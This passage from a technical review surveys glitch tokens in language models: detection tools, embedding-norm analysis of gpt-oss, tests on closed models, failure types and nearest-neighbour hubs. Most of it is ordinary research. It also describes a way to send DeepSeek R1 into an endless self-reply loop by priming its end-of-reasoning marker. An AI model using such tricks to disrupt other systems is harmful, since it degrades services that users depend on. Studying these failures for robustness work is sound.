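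A third approach is to search for tokens that make the model uncertain. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.11. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10. A model clearly asked to repeat a familiar token should be close to the first case.

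GlitchMiner guides its search with the gradient of the entropy, which indicates how a small change to the input embedding would affect the model's uncertainty. The tool can then concentrate on nearby tokens that are likely to raise that uncertainty. Wu and colleagues report that GlitchMiner found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods on ten models from five families.

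However, a search for high-entropy outputs could miss some of the clearest failures, because a model's output has low entropy when it is confidently wrong. For example, when users asked GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it very reliably answered "distribute".

### Why GlitchQuiz flags so many tokens

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test, GlitchQuiz, which is modelled on the way people learn language. The model must repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. To evaluate GlitchPatch, their method for repairing glitch tokens, Tang and colleagues ran these three tasks on the full vocabularies of ten models. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one task.

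Those rates are more than ten times the usual rate from Land and Bartolo's test, mainly because a single mistake counts as a failure. The repeated text must match the token byte for byte, the spelling must have every character in the right order, and the count must be exact. The models get one attempt at each task, and Tang and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. They also tested tokens that are fragments of characters, for which the model has to list or count raw bytes.

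Even well-trained tokens can fail at spelling and counting, as "hierarchy" did in GPT-3.5-turbo, because the model never receives a token's letters.

Tang and colleagues counted their results again under narrower definitions. Based on their figures, the table separates tokens the model can't repeat from those it repeats correctly but can't spell or count.

| Model | Can't repeat | Can repeat, can't spell | Fails only at counting | Total, share of vocabulary |
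|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 18.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 6,822 | 5,745 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 | 1,342 | 1,840 | 19.5% |

Across all ten models, the models can repeat 45% of the tokens that GlitchQuiz flags. When repetition is the only task, the flagged share of the vocabulary falls to between 6.8% and 9.6%.

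Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary. The 70B model has 56% fewer tokens on which it fails only at counting, but just 14% fewer that it can't repeat. Between the two Gemma models, which also share a vocabulary, the reductions are 51% and 7%. Counting errors therefore depend heavily on the model's general ability, while failures to repeat are more closely tied to particular tokens.

Tang and colleagues draw a different conclusion about counting. At least 80% of each vocabulary passes the task, which suggests to them that the failures are largely specific to particular tokens. Both conclusions could be true, since long or unusual strings are harder to count than short words and a stronger model gets more of them right. Neither observation shows that the tokens are rare in the training data. That would require comparing the failures with how often each token appears there, as Land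 and Bartolo did for OLMo.

Even the repetition task produces very different totals depending on the prompt and the scoring, as the next table shows for two small models. The first row covers only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and the model versions differ slightly between rows.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability always below 1% | 20 | 53 |
| Li and colleagues: fails at repeating, spelling or counting | about 2,300 | about 1,020 |
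| Zhang and colleagues: fails at repeating | 6,425 | about 2,780 |
| Tang and colleagues: fails at repeating | not tested | 3,058 |

Zhang and colleagues used only one of the three tasks but found more than twice as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues, probably because Li and colleagues made the task easier. Their prompts included three solved examples and the opening words of the answer, while Zhang and colleagues only asked the model to repeat the token.

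The gap between the first row and the others comes mostly from the threshold. If a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, it writes the wrong one and fails an ordinary repetition test, even though 30% is far above Land and Bartolo's threshold. Exact matching may add failures that have little to do with training, since models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens.

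Land and Bartolo's strict test is better than GlitchQuiz for finding tokens that were missing from training. GlitchQuiz is more useful for predicting which strings a particular model will get wrong.

### Junk tokens with long vectors

In September 2025, an independent researcher published a study of gpt-oss in which both the weights and the answers proved useful. Because gpt-oss shares the o200k vocabulary with GPT-5, its public weights can help identify tokens that might confuse GPT-5, whose weights are not public.

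The researcher calculated the norm of each row in the embedding matrix, apparently that of the 120-billion-parameter version. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms of around 2. They were reserved placeholders, single bytes (including those that UTF-8 never uses), and one five-byte sequence. The sequence contains two Chinese characters that together mean "border gate", the first encoded as two bytes in an older encoding and the second as three bytes in UTF-8. The group's small norms are consistent with weight decay having shrunk the vectors of tokens that never appeared in training.

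In principle, the group could even reveal how long OpenAI trained the model. If weight decay shrank these rows from a starting norm *n*<sub>0</sub> to a final norm *n*, the number of steps is

*t* = log(*n*/*n*<sub>0</sub>) / log(1 − ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. But OpenAI has not published these settings, and the learning rate probably changed during training.

The junk phrases in o200k were not in the low-norm group. Many were near the opposite end of the range, as these examples show.

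| Token | Description | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| " accordingly" | English word | 246.7 |
| " code" | English word | 243.7 |
| "ocode" | probably a fragment of " pseudocode" | 235.1 |
| "еиԥшым" | Abkhaz | 207.8 |
| "彩娱乐彩票" | Chinese gambling phrase | 207.7 |
| "大香蕉网" | apparently the name of an adult website | 199.8 |
| Placeholders and unused bytes | never in training, probably | about 2 |

The English words may have long vectors because they occur often in reasoning about code. Nobody has established why the junk tokens have long vectors too. Unlike GPT-J's rare tokens, they are not near the centroid, but they are more similar to one another than average. Possibly the phrases appeared in training, but rarely, and Adam enlarged their updates, as it does for rare tokens in general.

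To test whether these phrases had appeared in the models' training data, the researcher asked GPT-5 about a token that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5's answer identified the token as Chinese, connected it with watching something and listed some of its characters. The model receives only a vector for the whole phrase, so it could hardly have produced this answer unless the token had appeared in its training data.

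The researcher then tested three GPT-5 models and two gpt-oss models on about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. Each model tried four times to translate each token and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. All five models failed all four attempts on 11 of the tokens. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary and served as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

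The correct answers are good evidence that OpenAI trained these models on text containing phrases from adult and gambling websites. Membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, is usually very difficult with large commercial models. The unusual tokens make it easier here because the model could have learned their meaning from few other strings.

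The wrong answers are much weaker evidence that a phrase was absent from the training data, although the researcher interpreted them as showing this. GPT-5 mini got only 4 of the 49 tokens right every time, compared with 18 for GPT-5. Unless OpenAI trained the two models on very different data, the smaller model must have failed on many phrases that were in its training data.

The results also don't show where the phrases came from. Some occur in spam projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and in lists of banned words for content moderation. The models tended to recognize tokens that had more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. GitHub may therefore have been a source, but phrases with more results there may simply be more common everywhere.

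A reader of the study objected that many factors affect a vector's norm, and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The reader added that the explanation of the low-norm group assumes the embeddings are untied and subject to weight decay. The first objection is more serious for the high-norm vectors, which have no agreed explanation. The low-norm group is easier to interpret because it consists almost entirely of tokens that cannot appear in ordinary text.

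The gpt-oss embeddings show that short vectors identify tokens that were absent from training, but not all of those that the model learned badly. Selecting the 2% of o200k tokens with the lowest norms would give about 4,000 tokens. These would include all 936 in the low-norm group but not the gambling phrases, whose norms are well above the cutoff. GPT-4o often failed to repeat phrases of this kind. A search by direction or cluster might find them, because their vectors resemble one another, but a behavioural test is more reliable.

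Behavioural tests can also be ambiguous. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that means "people". It failed the test, but the answer suggests that it had learned roughly what the token means.

### Testing closed models

GlitchHunter needs a model's embeddings, GlitchProber its activations and GlitchMiner its gradients, so none of them works directly on a model available only through a company's service. The usual alternative is to collect suspicious strings elsewhere and ask the closed model to copy them.

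Open models with the same vocabulary are the best source of such strings. OpenAI's chat models used the cl100k vocabulary before GPT-4o, so Land and Bartolo tested them with tokens already confirmed as under-trained in open models that use it. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. If only the tokenizer is public, as with Claude 2, one can look for long tokens that are part of even longer ones. For example, "CandidateFaciNum" is part of "iCandidateFaciNum", so it is probably a leftover fragment.

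The wording of the request matters because chat models often tidy up text. Land and Bartolo presented the test as a programming task, asking the model to put the strings, described as passwords, unchanged in a Python list, one per line. They added a label in front of some strings, partly so that none began with a space. Other prompts also worked, but this one produced fewer false alarms.

The same test can show which models are related. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This is consistent with evidence from a leaked early version, which suggested that Mistral might have built the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed instead on tokens typical of Mistral's own open models.

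A token that fails in one model is only a candidate for failure in another, even when both use the same vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 shared 1,827 glitch tokens, an overlap of 65%. For the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the overlap was only 34%. If the vocabulary is secret, as with current Claude models, a tester can see that the model copied a string incorrectly, but not whether the tokenizer treated that string as one token or several.

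## What goes wrong when a model reads or must write such a token

A request to repeat a rare token can fail when the model reads the token or when it writes it. On reading, the token's input vector may carry almost no information, so the model has to infer the token from context. On writing, training may have pushed the token's logit so low that the model outputs a different token. If the input and output embeddings are untied, a token can have either problem without the other.

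### Tracing a request to repeat a string

A model can repeat a word whose meaning it hasn't learned. Attention at the position where the answer begins selects the word in the prompt and passes on information from it, which later layers turn into a hidden state that raises the word's logit.

A model can copy even a new string, as long as it consists of familiar tokens. In Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition test, GPT-J copied all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens.

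The table shows how copying can fail, using invented logits. The best competing token always has a logit of 3.

| Token to repeat | Logit without copying | Added by copying | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | −2 | +10 | 8 | Correct |
| Token with an uninformative input vector | −2 | +1 | −1 | Wrong |
| Token with a very low output logit | −12 | +10 | −2 | Wrong |
| Token with both problems | −12 | +1 | −11 | Wrong |

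In the second row, the model fails to identify the token it should copy. In the third, it identifies the token and raises its logit as much as it would for an ordinary word, but that logit is still 5 below the competitor's, so the token is about 150 times less probable than the competitor.

Comparing several answers sometimes shows whether a model failed to read a token or failed to write it, which a single wrong answer doesn't show. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "龍喚士", one of the Puzzle & Dragons tokens, it sometimes wrote " Dragonbound", another anomalous token. When they asked it to repeat " Dragonbound", it always answered "Deity". Since the model could write " Dragonbound", it probably failed to read it.

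The DeepSeek-V3 token "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" shows the opposite problem. According to a reader's comment on *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, the model always identifies this token as "^", a common symbol for marking a superscript. The model seems to have learned what the token stands for, but not how to write it. The reader also noticed that the tokenizer splits the string into five other tokens when it is in quotation marks, so a test that always quotes the string would miss this failure.

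### Substituted words

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* is the January 2025 post behind Willison's note on " Nameeee". Its author removed vocabulary entries with nonstandard characters, including most of the Chinese ones, and asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens twice. The author then explored the failures by hand in V3 and in R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

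DeepSeek substituted different words for " Nameeee" depending on the sentence. Asked "Who is John Nameeee?", it wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist, among others. Asked for "Nameeee plus Nameeee", it sometimes treated the question as "one plus one". One would expect this if the token's vector contained little information and the model relied on the surrounding words. The vectors for "Kapunoang" and "referentziak" seem to contain even less information. DeepSeek replaced these tokens with a random word that fitted the context or a copy of the previous word, or left them out. The author guesses that such tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data.

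Other vectors clearly contain some information. DeepSeek turned "everydaycalculation" into names such as "percentcalc" and "FractionCal". It associated "kasarangang", the Cebuano word for "moderate", with "temperature" and "°C", probably because Cebuano Wikipedia often describes temperatures as moderate.

Fragments usually turned into the longer strings they come from: "VERTISEMENT" became "ADVERTISEMENT" and "reeNode" became "TreeNode". In training, these fragments would almost always have come right after the missing letters, so the model had few examples of words that start with them.

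Earlier models made similar substitutions. Willison reported that in June 2023, GPT-4 treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. After they deleted one space, so that the name became the token " TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry. Tang and colleagues give a current example that also depends on a single space. The model they tested correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but it describes the single token "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

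Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of the many thousands of answers GPT-3 gave to their repetition prompts contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer". The pieces "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also appeared regularly, though less often. GPT-3 could repeat " newcom" without difficulty when asked. The pattern remains unexplained and did not appear in GPT-2 or GPT-J.

### Evasion and invented spelling

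Some GPT-3 answers avoided the request, for example "You are not authorized to access this information." The answers could also change from one attempt to the next, even at temperature 0. Perhaps several candidate tokens had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding differences determined which one ranked highest. An uninformative input vector could easily cause such near-ties.

When asked to spell a glitch token, models often spell a different word. Li and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 spelled "oreAndOnline" as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" and that GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "PostalCodesNL" as "N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R".

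*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples from a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The model spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The token is the end of the German word "Beispiele" ("examples"), so the model had apparently learned the token's meaning but not its spelling. It also answered that "Kapunoang" has three letters, when it has nine.

### Endless repetition and early stopping

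With the right prompts, the Cebuano token "talagsaon" made DeepSeek produce blank characters endlessly. But according to the DeepSeek post, V3 and R1 sometimes fall into repetition even when the conversation contains no glitch tokens.

Such tokens can make a model stop early. R1 sometimes reads " Nameeee" as the control marker that ends its reasoning, so it breaks off and its output becomes confused. When asked in 2023 to repeat some of the longer anomalous strings, ChatGPT wrote only the first part and stopped where another anomalous token began. Similarly, text-davinci-003 spelled "StreamerBot" as "S-t-r-e-a-m-e-r".

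The DeepSeek post also describes a way to produce a loop on purpose. V3 handles the end-of-reasoning marker normally, but R1 does not. If a user first discusses the marker with V3 and then switches to R1, the earlier messages supply the marker's meaning. R1 then tries to end its reasoning, treats its own attempt as a message from the user, and replies to itself indefinitely.

### How common each kind of failure is

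Strange answers such as "distribute" are fairly rare. Li and colleagues sorted the failures of seven models into five types. The table gives each type's share of the failures for four of these models when asked to repeat a token.

| Model | Misspelling | Unrelated answer | Echo of the prompt or request for clarification | Random symbols | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 12.8% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 53.2% | 0% |
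| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1% | 1.5% | 16.2% | 80.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 72.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 29.7% | 0% |

The "random symbols" type applies only to tokens without letters, such as a string of brackets. The figures for OpenAI's models are therefore high partly because their vocabularies contain many punctuation tokens. The refusals include GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, probably because of its safety training.

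Glitch tokens also led to longer answers. When Li and colleagues set no length limit, answers averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

### What happens inside the layers

For their GlitchProber study, Zhang and colleagues compared the attention weights and feed-forward activity of Llama 2 7B on 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and 6,425 prompts with normal ones. Each feed-forward network, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, computes two vectors from its input, *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub>, and combines them:

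output = (σ(*Z*<sub>1</sub>) ⊙ *Z*<sub>2</sub>) *W*

Here σ is a fixed function, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and *W* is a learned matrix. The first factor, σ(*Z*<sub>1</sub>), is the gate, and *Z*<sub>2</sub> is the data. A gate entry near zero blocks the matching data entry.

Attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were irregular. The contrast was sharper in Qwen-7B, where most weights for normal tokens were between 0 and 0.2 and those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. In Mistral 7B, typical values were about 0.5 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the gate and data values to two dimensions. In all three models, the normal tokens formed a dense cluster and the glitch tokens were widely scattered.

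To compare layers, Fan and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. For example, the distance between the values {0, 1} and {2, 3} is 2. In Llama 2, the distances were largest in layers 19 to 31, closest to the output. They found the same growth with depth in Mistral 7B, and larger differences in the gate and data values than in the output of attention.

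Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layers gradually amplify a small initial disturbance. This is plausible, but glitch and normal tokens also differ in other ways. Nearly half of the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B contain characters outside the basic English set, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues also define glitch tokens as those the model fails to repeat, so the model's answers differ between the two groups by definition. That difference should show up most in the layers where the model settles on its answer. Their repair experiment is better evidence that the activations matter, because pushing MLP values towards the normal range let the model repeat some tokens it had failed on.

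### Failures in realistic tasks

Few people ask a model to repeat isolated strings. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published results for five open models on tasks closer to ordinary use. For each model, they drew 2,000 tokens at random from all those that had failed at repeating, spelling or counting. They then put each token into three tasks:

- answering a question about something whose name contains the token;
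- copying a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly;
- completing a function in which the token is the name of a variable or of the function itself.

| Task | Mean accuracy | Gemma-4-E4B (lowest) | Llama-3.1-70B (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a name | 43.7% | 36.4% | 46.5% |
| Exact copying | 39.5% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Code completion | 52.6% | 45.6% | 56.3% |

The overall mean was 45.2%. On average, the models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens, from 67.4% for Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. The failures tended to affect the same tokens. If they were independent, the models would have passed all three tasks for about 9% of tokens (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526), but they passed all three for 29%.

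Tang and colleagues did not run these tasks with normal tokens, so we can't tell directly how many errors came from the glitch tokens and how many from other causes, such as the difficulty of copying a long sentence exactly. But when they gave the models the same strings encoded as better-chosen tokens, mean accuracy rose to 67.8%, which suggests that tokenization accounts for at least 22.6 percentage points of the shortfall.

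Most of the damage seems to be limited to the glitch token itself. In a separate test, three of the models read sentences containing a glitch token and correctly answered 89.4% of questions about other words in the same sentence. Glitch tokens are also uncommon in standard benchmarks. Across ten models, an average of 1.9% of the questions in four benchmarks contained one, although the figure was 7.6% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

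### Well-trained tokens that fail in pairs

A token can also fail when there is little reason to think it is under-trained. Jang, Lee and colleagues show this in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, using tokens that contain only part of a character.

One of their examples is "サーミ能", which combines Japanese katakana with a Chinese character. The character ミ consists of the bytes E3 83 9F. The tokenizer splits the string inside that character, so the first token is "サー" plus E3 83, and the second is 9F plus "能". The byte 9F can end many different characters, so the model has to use the previous token to identify the right one. Jang and colleagues suspected that such tokens depend so heavily on their usual neighbours that an unfamiliar neighbour would confuse the model.

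They ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the half that looked less trained. From the rest, they made as many as 100 pairs of incomplete tokens per model. Each pair mixed writing systems, so it was unlikely to have appeared in training. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with almost the same ranks. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model failed to repeat it with every one of four prompts.

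They then ran the test again with the same strings split at character boundaries, so "サーミ能" became "サー", "ミ" and "能". The tokenizer never produces these sequences from the full string, and they contain more tokens, so one might expect them to be harder to repeat.

| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Same strings, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
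| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In four of the five models, the new split made the strings much easier to repeat, so the strings themselves were not the main problem. Jang and colleagues could not explain why Command R was the exception, though they note that its vocabulary is about twice as large as the other models' vocabularies.

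The ranking is estimated from the weights, so some tokens in the better half may still have been poorly trained. But the complete tokens had nearly the same ranks and rarely failed, so under-training is unlikely to explain the difference. The model had probably learned to use each incomplete token only next to certain others.

### Problems that may have nothing to do with rare tokens

People sometimes call any bizarre output a "glitch", which makes glitch tokens seem more common in new models than the evidence shows. For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, but such loops can have causes other than glitch tokens. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times while reasoning. According to the reply, this is a known problem that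 also affects other models. "Are" is one of the most common English words, and nobody in the thread identified a rare token that might have triggered the loop.

Tang and colleagues also cite a case involving Claude Opus 5, described in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026). When the entire prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash, Claude often wrote text that looked like somebody else's prompt or a whole conversation, instead of asking what the user meant. Hruss at first thought that Claude was leaking other users' messages, but then concluded that it was continuing a prompt that looked unfinished. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, would do the same. When asked about the text afterwards, Claude consistently attributed it to the user.

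Other users had mixed success reproducing this. One saw the behaviour in about 70% of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded through the developer interface. Hruss found it seemed to work on Opus 4.8 too.

No one in the discussion traced the behaviour to a rare token. The words in the prompt are common, and Claude evidently read them correctly, because "see the story below" produced a story and "see the math proof below" produced a proof. But rare tokens can cause similar behaviour. DeepSeek also began to act like a base model when its prompt contained many control markers, and sometimes after shorter prompts of ordinary glitch tokens.

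The dash in the Claude prompt is harder to rule out, because one user could reproduce the behaviour only after changing how the dash was written. A good test would be to give Claude the same text encoded as different tokens, as Jang and colleagues did with their pairs. Anthropic would have to run this test, because outsiders can send Claude only text.

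## Nearest-neighbour hubs and misleading interpretability results

Rare tokens also mislead people who study a model's vectors. To find out what a vector represents, researchers often list the tokens closest to it or the tokens it would make most probable. Rare tokens can fill either list even when they are unrelated to the vector.

### Neighbour counts and hubs

In a set of points, the neighbour count *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the number of points that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. The average count is always *k*, because each point has *k* nearest neighbours. A hub is a point whose count is far above that average.

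Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured hubness by the skewness of the counts:

*S* = E[(*N<sub>k</sub>* − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ is the mean count and σ the standard deviation. The skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around the mean, and large and positive if a few points have very high counts.

Suppose one point is at (0, 0) and four others are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With *k* = 1, all four outer points have the centre as their nearest neighbour, because it is 1 away and the closest outer point is 1.41 away. The centre is equally close to all four outer points, so any one of them can be chosen as its nearest neighbour. The numbers of times the five points are chosen as nearest neighbours are then 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the skewness of these counts is 1.29.

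Random points have hardly any hubs in a few dimensions, but this changes quickly as dimensions are added. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and calculated the skewness for *k* = 5, using Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

| Dimensions | Uniform distribution | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

The hubs are the points closest to the centre. Standard normal points in 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2's embeddings, are about √768 = 27.7 from the centre, because the squared distance is the sum of 768 squared coordinates that average 1. Two such points are about √1536 = 39.2 apart, because their difference has twice the variance in each coordinate. Both distances vary little, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.0, an effect called concentration of distances.

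A point at the centre would be 27.7 from a typical point, while that point's other neighbours would nearly all be more than 35 away. The central point would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every point. Random points never land at the centre, but some land slightly closer to it than others. A point 26.3 from the centre, two standard deviations closer than average, is about 38.2 from a typical point. That is only 1 less than usual, but it puts the point on many more nearest-neighbour lists because the other distances are so similar. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this difference in distance grows with the number of dimensions once there are enough of them.

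Across 50 real data sets, the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions, and 0.80 with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively used. Real data often form clusters, and the hubs tended to be near the centre of their own cluster.

Cosine distance produced no hubs for normally distributed points centred on zero. It ignores length, so it effectively places all the points on a sphere, where none is more central than another. Most token embeddings are not centred on zero, so vectors that point in roughly the average direction can still become hubs by cosine distance.

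### Useful hubs and junk hubs in language models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They used *k* = 10 and counted a point as a hub if its neighbour count was at least 100.

They first compared hidden states with output embeddings, as a model does when it predicts the next token. They gave each model 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and treated the ten most probable next tokens as a passage's nearest neighbours. In effect, the distance between passage *x* and token *y* is 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*). They proved that these distances do not concentrate unless the model's predictions approach a uniform distribution.

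There were still about 500 hubs per model, and the skewness was above 40 in every test. But these hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which are plausible continuations of many passages. Among the hubs, a token's neighbour count had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 with its frequency in the collection the passages came from. The correlation was much weaker with frequencies in other kinds of text. For Pythia's hubs on a sample of the Pile, it was 0.71 with frequencies in that sample but 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books.

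Predictions of hubs were also more accurate than predictions of other tokens, for all five models and all three collections. When Pythia's top prediction on the Pile sample was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Part of this difference may be because common words are easier to predict, but the difference gives no reason to remove these hubs.

The results were very different when Nielsen and colleagues compared output embeddings with one another, as a researcher looking for similar words might do.

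| Model | Hubs by Euclidean distance | Highest count | Highest count by cosine distance | Examples of Euclidean hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 7,010 | 480 | A line break followed by 11 spaces |
| OLMo-7B | 182 | 16,758 | 153 | "remn", "glimp", "taxp" |
| OPT-6.7B | 121 | 49,567 | 17,868 | The padding marker, "madeupword0000" |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 15,492 | 5,908 | "октя", "февр", "сент" |
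| Llama-3-8B | 154 | 75,630 | 9,633 | Long runs of the block character ▍ |

One Llama token is among the ten nearest neighbours of 59% of the vocabulary, and one OPT token is a neighbour of nearly every other token. Many of the example hubs look like leftover BPE fragments. The tokens "remn" and "glimp" come from "remnant" and "glimpse", and the three Mistral examples come from the Russian names for October, February and September. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found the token " taxp" to be under-trained in GPT-NeoX.

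Nielsen and colleagues judged by eye that the hubs were junk and did not test whether they were under-trained. The hubs' neighbour counts did not rise with frequency in the three collections. In Pythia, most hubs never occurred in the Pile sample, which is consistent with under-training but could also result from differences in formatting.

Concentration of distances explains only some of these results. In Pythia and OPT, no two output embeddings are very close together, as concentration predicts. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, the distances range down to zero, but these models also have hubs. Nielsen and colleagues leave the reason open. Under-trained tokens could account for both the hubs and the distances near zero, because the vectors of unused tokens often end up almost identical. If a group of these vectors is near the centre, they are extremely close to one another and unusually close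 to all the other embeddings.

In OLMo, switching to cosine distance leaves only two hubs, which suggests that vector length causes most of the problem in that model. Many strong hubs remain in Llama and OPT, so the switch is not a reliable remedy.

Some hubs are unrelated to rare tokens. Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs when they compared the final hidden states of whole passages. In Pythia, a passage citing work on packing boxes was a near neighbour of one about a postcard company.

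### The clusters that led to the discovery of glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens through junk hubs. They were grouping the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of several cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The clusters mostly made sense, but when they looked up the token nearest to each centre to label its cluster, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp".

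GPT-J's published distances are enough to explain this. An ordinary token is about 1.003 from the centroid of the whole vocabulary, so two ordinary tokens in unrelated directions from the centroid should be √(1.003² + 1.003²) = 1.418 apart. *Mapping the semantic void* reports a close average of 1.419 for ten million random pairs. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from the centroid, which puts it √(1.003² + 0.063²) = 1.005 from an ordinary token. A related word is closer than that only if its cosine similarity to the ordinary token, measured from the centroid, is above about 0.5.

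The centre of a cluster is an average, and averaging moves it towards the centroid. The next table shows the same calculation for averages of unrelated tokens.

| Tokens averaged | Distance from the average to each of them | Distance from the average to " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The average of as few as three token embeddings is closer to the glitch token than to any of the tokens averaged. Real clusters contain related words, so their centres are farther from the overall centroid, but a member is the nearest token only if the members are very similar to one another.

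The strange tokens were rarely members of the clusters they seemed to label. This can happen because the nearest-neighbour relation is not symmetric. A glitch token can be the closest token to a hundred cluster centres, but k-means assigns it only to the centre closest to it. Many of the strange tokens ended up together in a few clusters of their own.

Rumbelow and Watkins also listed the nearest tokens by cosine distance, and anomalous tokens appeared on the lists for almost every token they tried. This also follows from GPT-J's geometry. The centroid has a norm of 1.718 and an ordinary vector has a norm of about 1.99, so two ordinary tokens have a cosine similarity of about (1.718/1.99)² = 0.75. An ordinary token and one at the centroid have a higher similarity, about 1.718/1.99 = 0.86.

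One reader identified the effect as hubness. Another noted that it also occurs outside language models, and that music researchers had once struggled to understand why their search system kept returning the same Joni Mitchell song.

Hubness explains why central tokens appear on so many nearest-neighbour lists, but not why those tokens are junk. Chance can't explain it either. If GPT-J's embeddings were normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, with an average distance of 1.003 from the centre, the standard deviation of that distance would be about 0.011, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" would be 85 standard deviations closer than average. Training must have put it there, probably through the bias that GPT-J's embedding layer adds to every token.

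Neel Nanda's explanation fills this gap by looking at how training treats rare tokens in GPT-2's tied embeddings. But it doesn't cover GPT-J, whose embeddings are untied, or explain why the strange tokens are near the centroid in GPT2-small and far from it in GPT2-xl.

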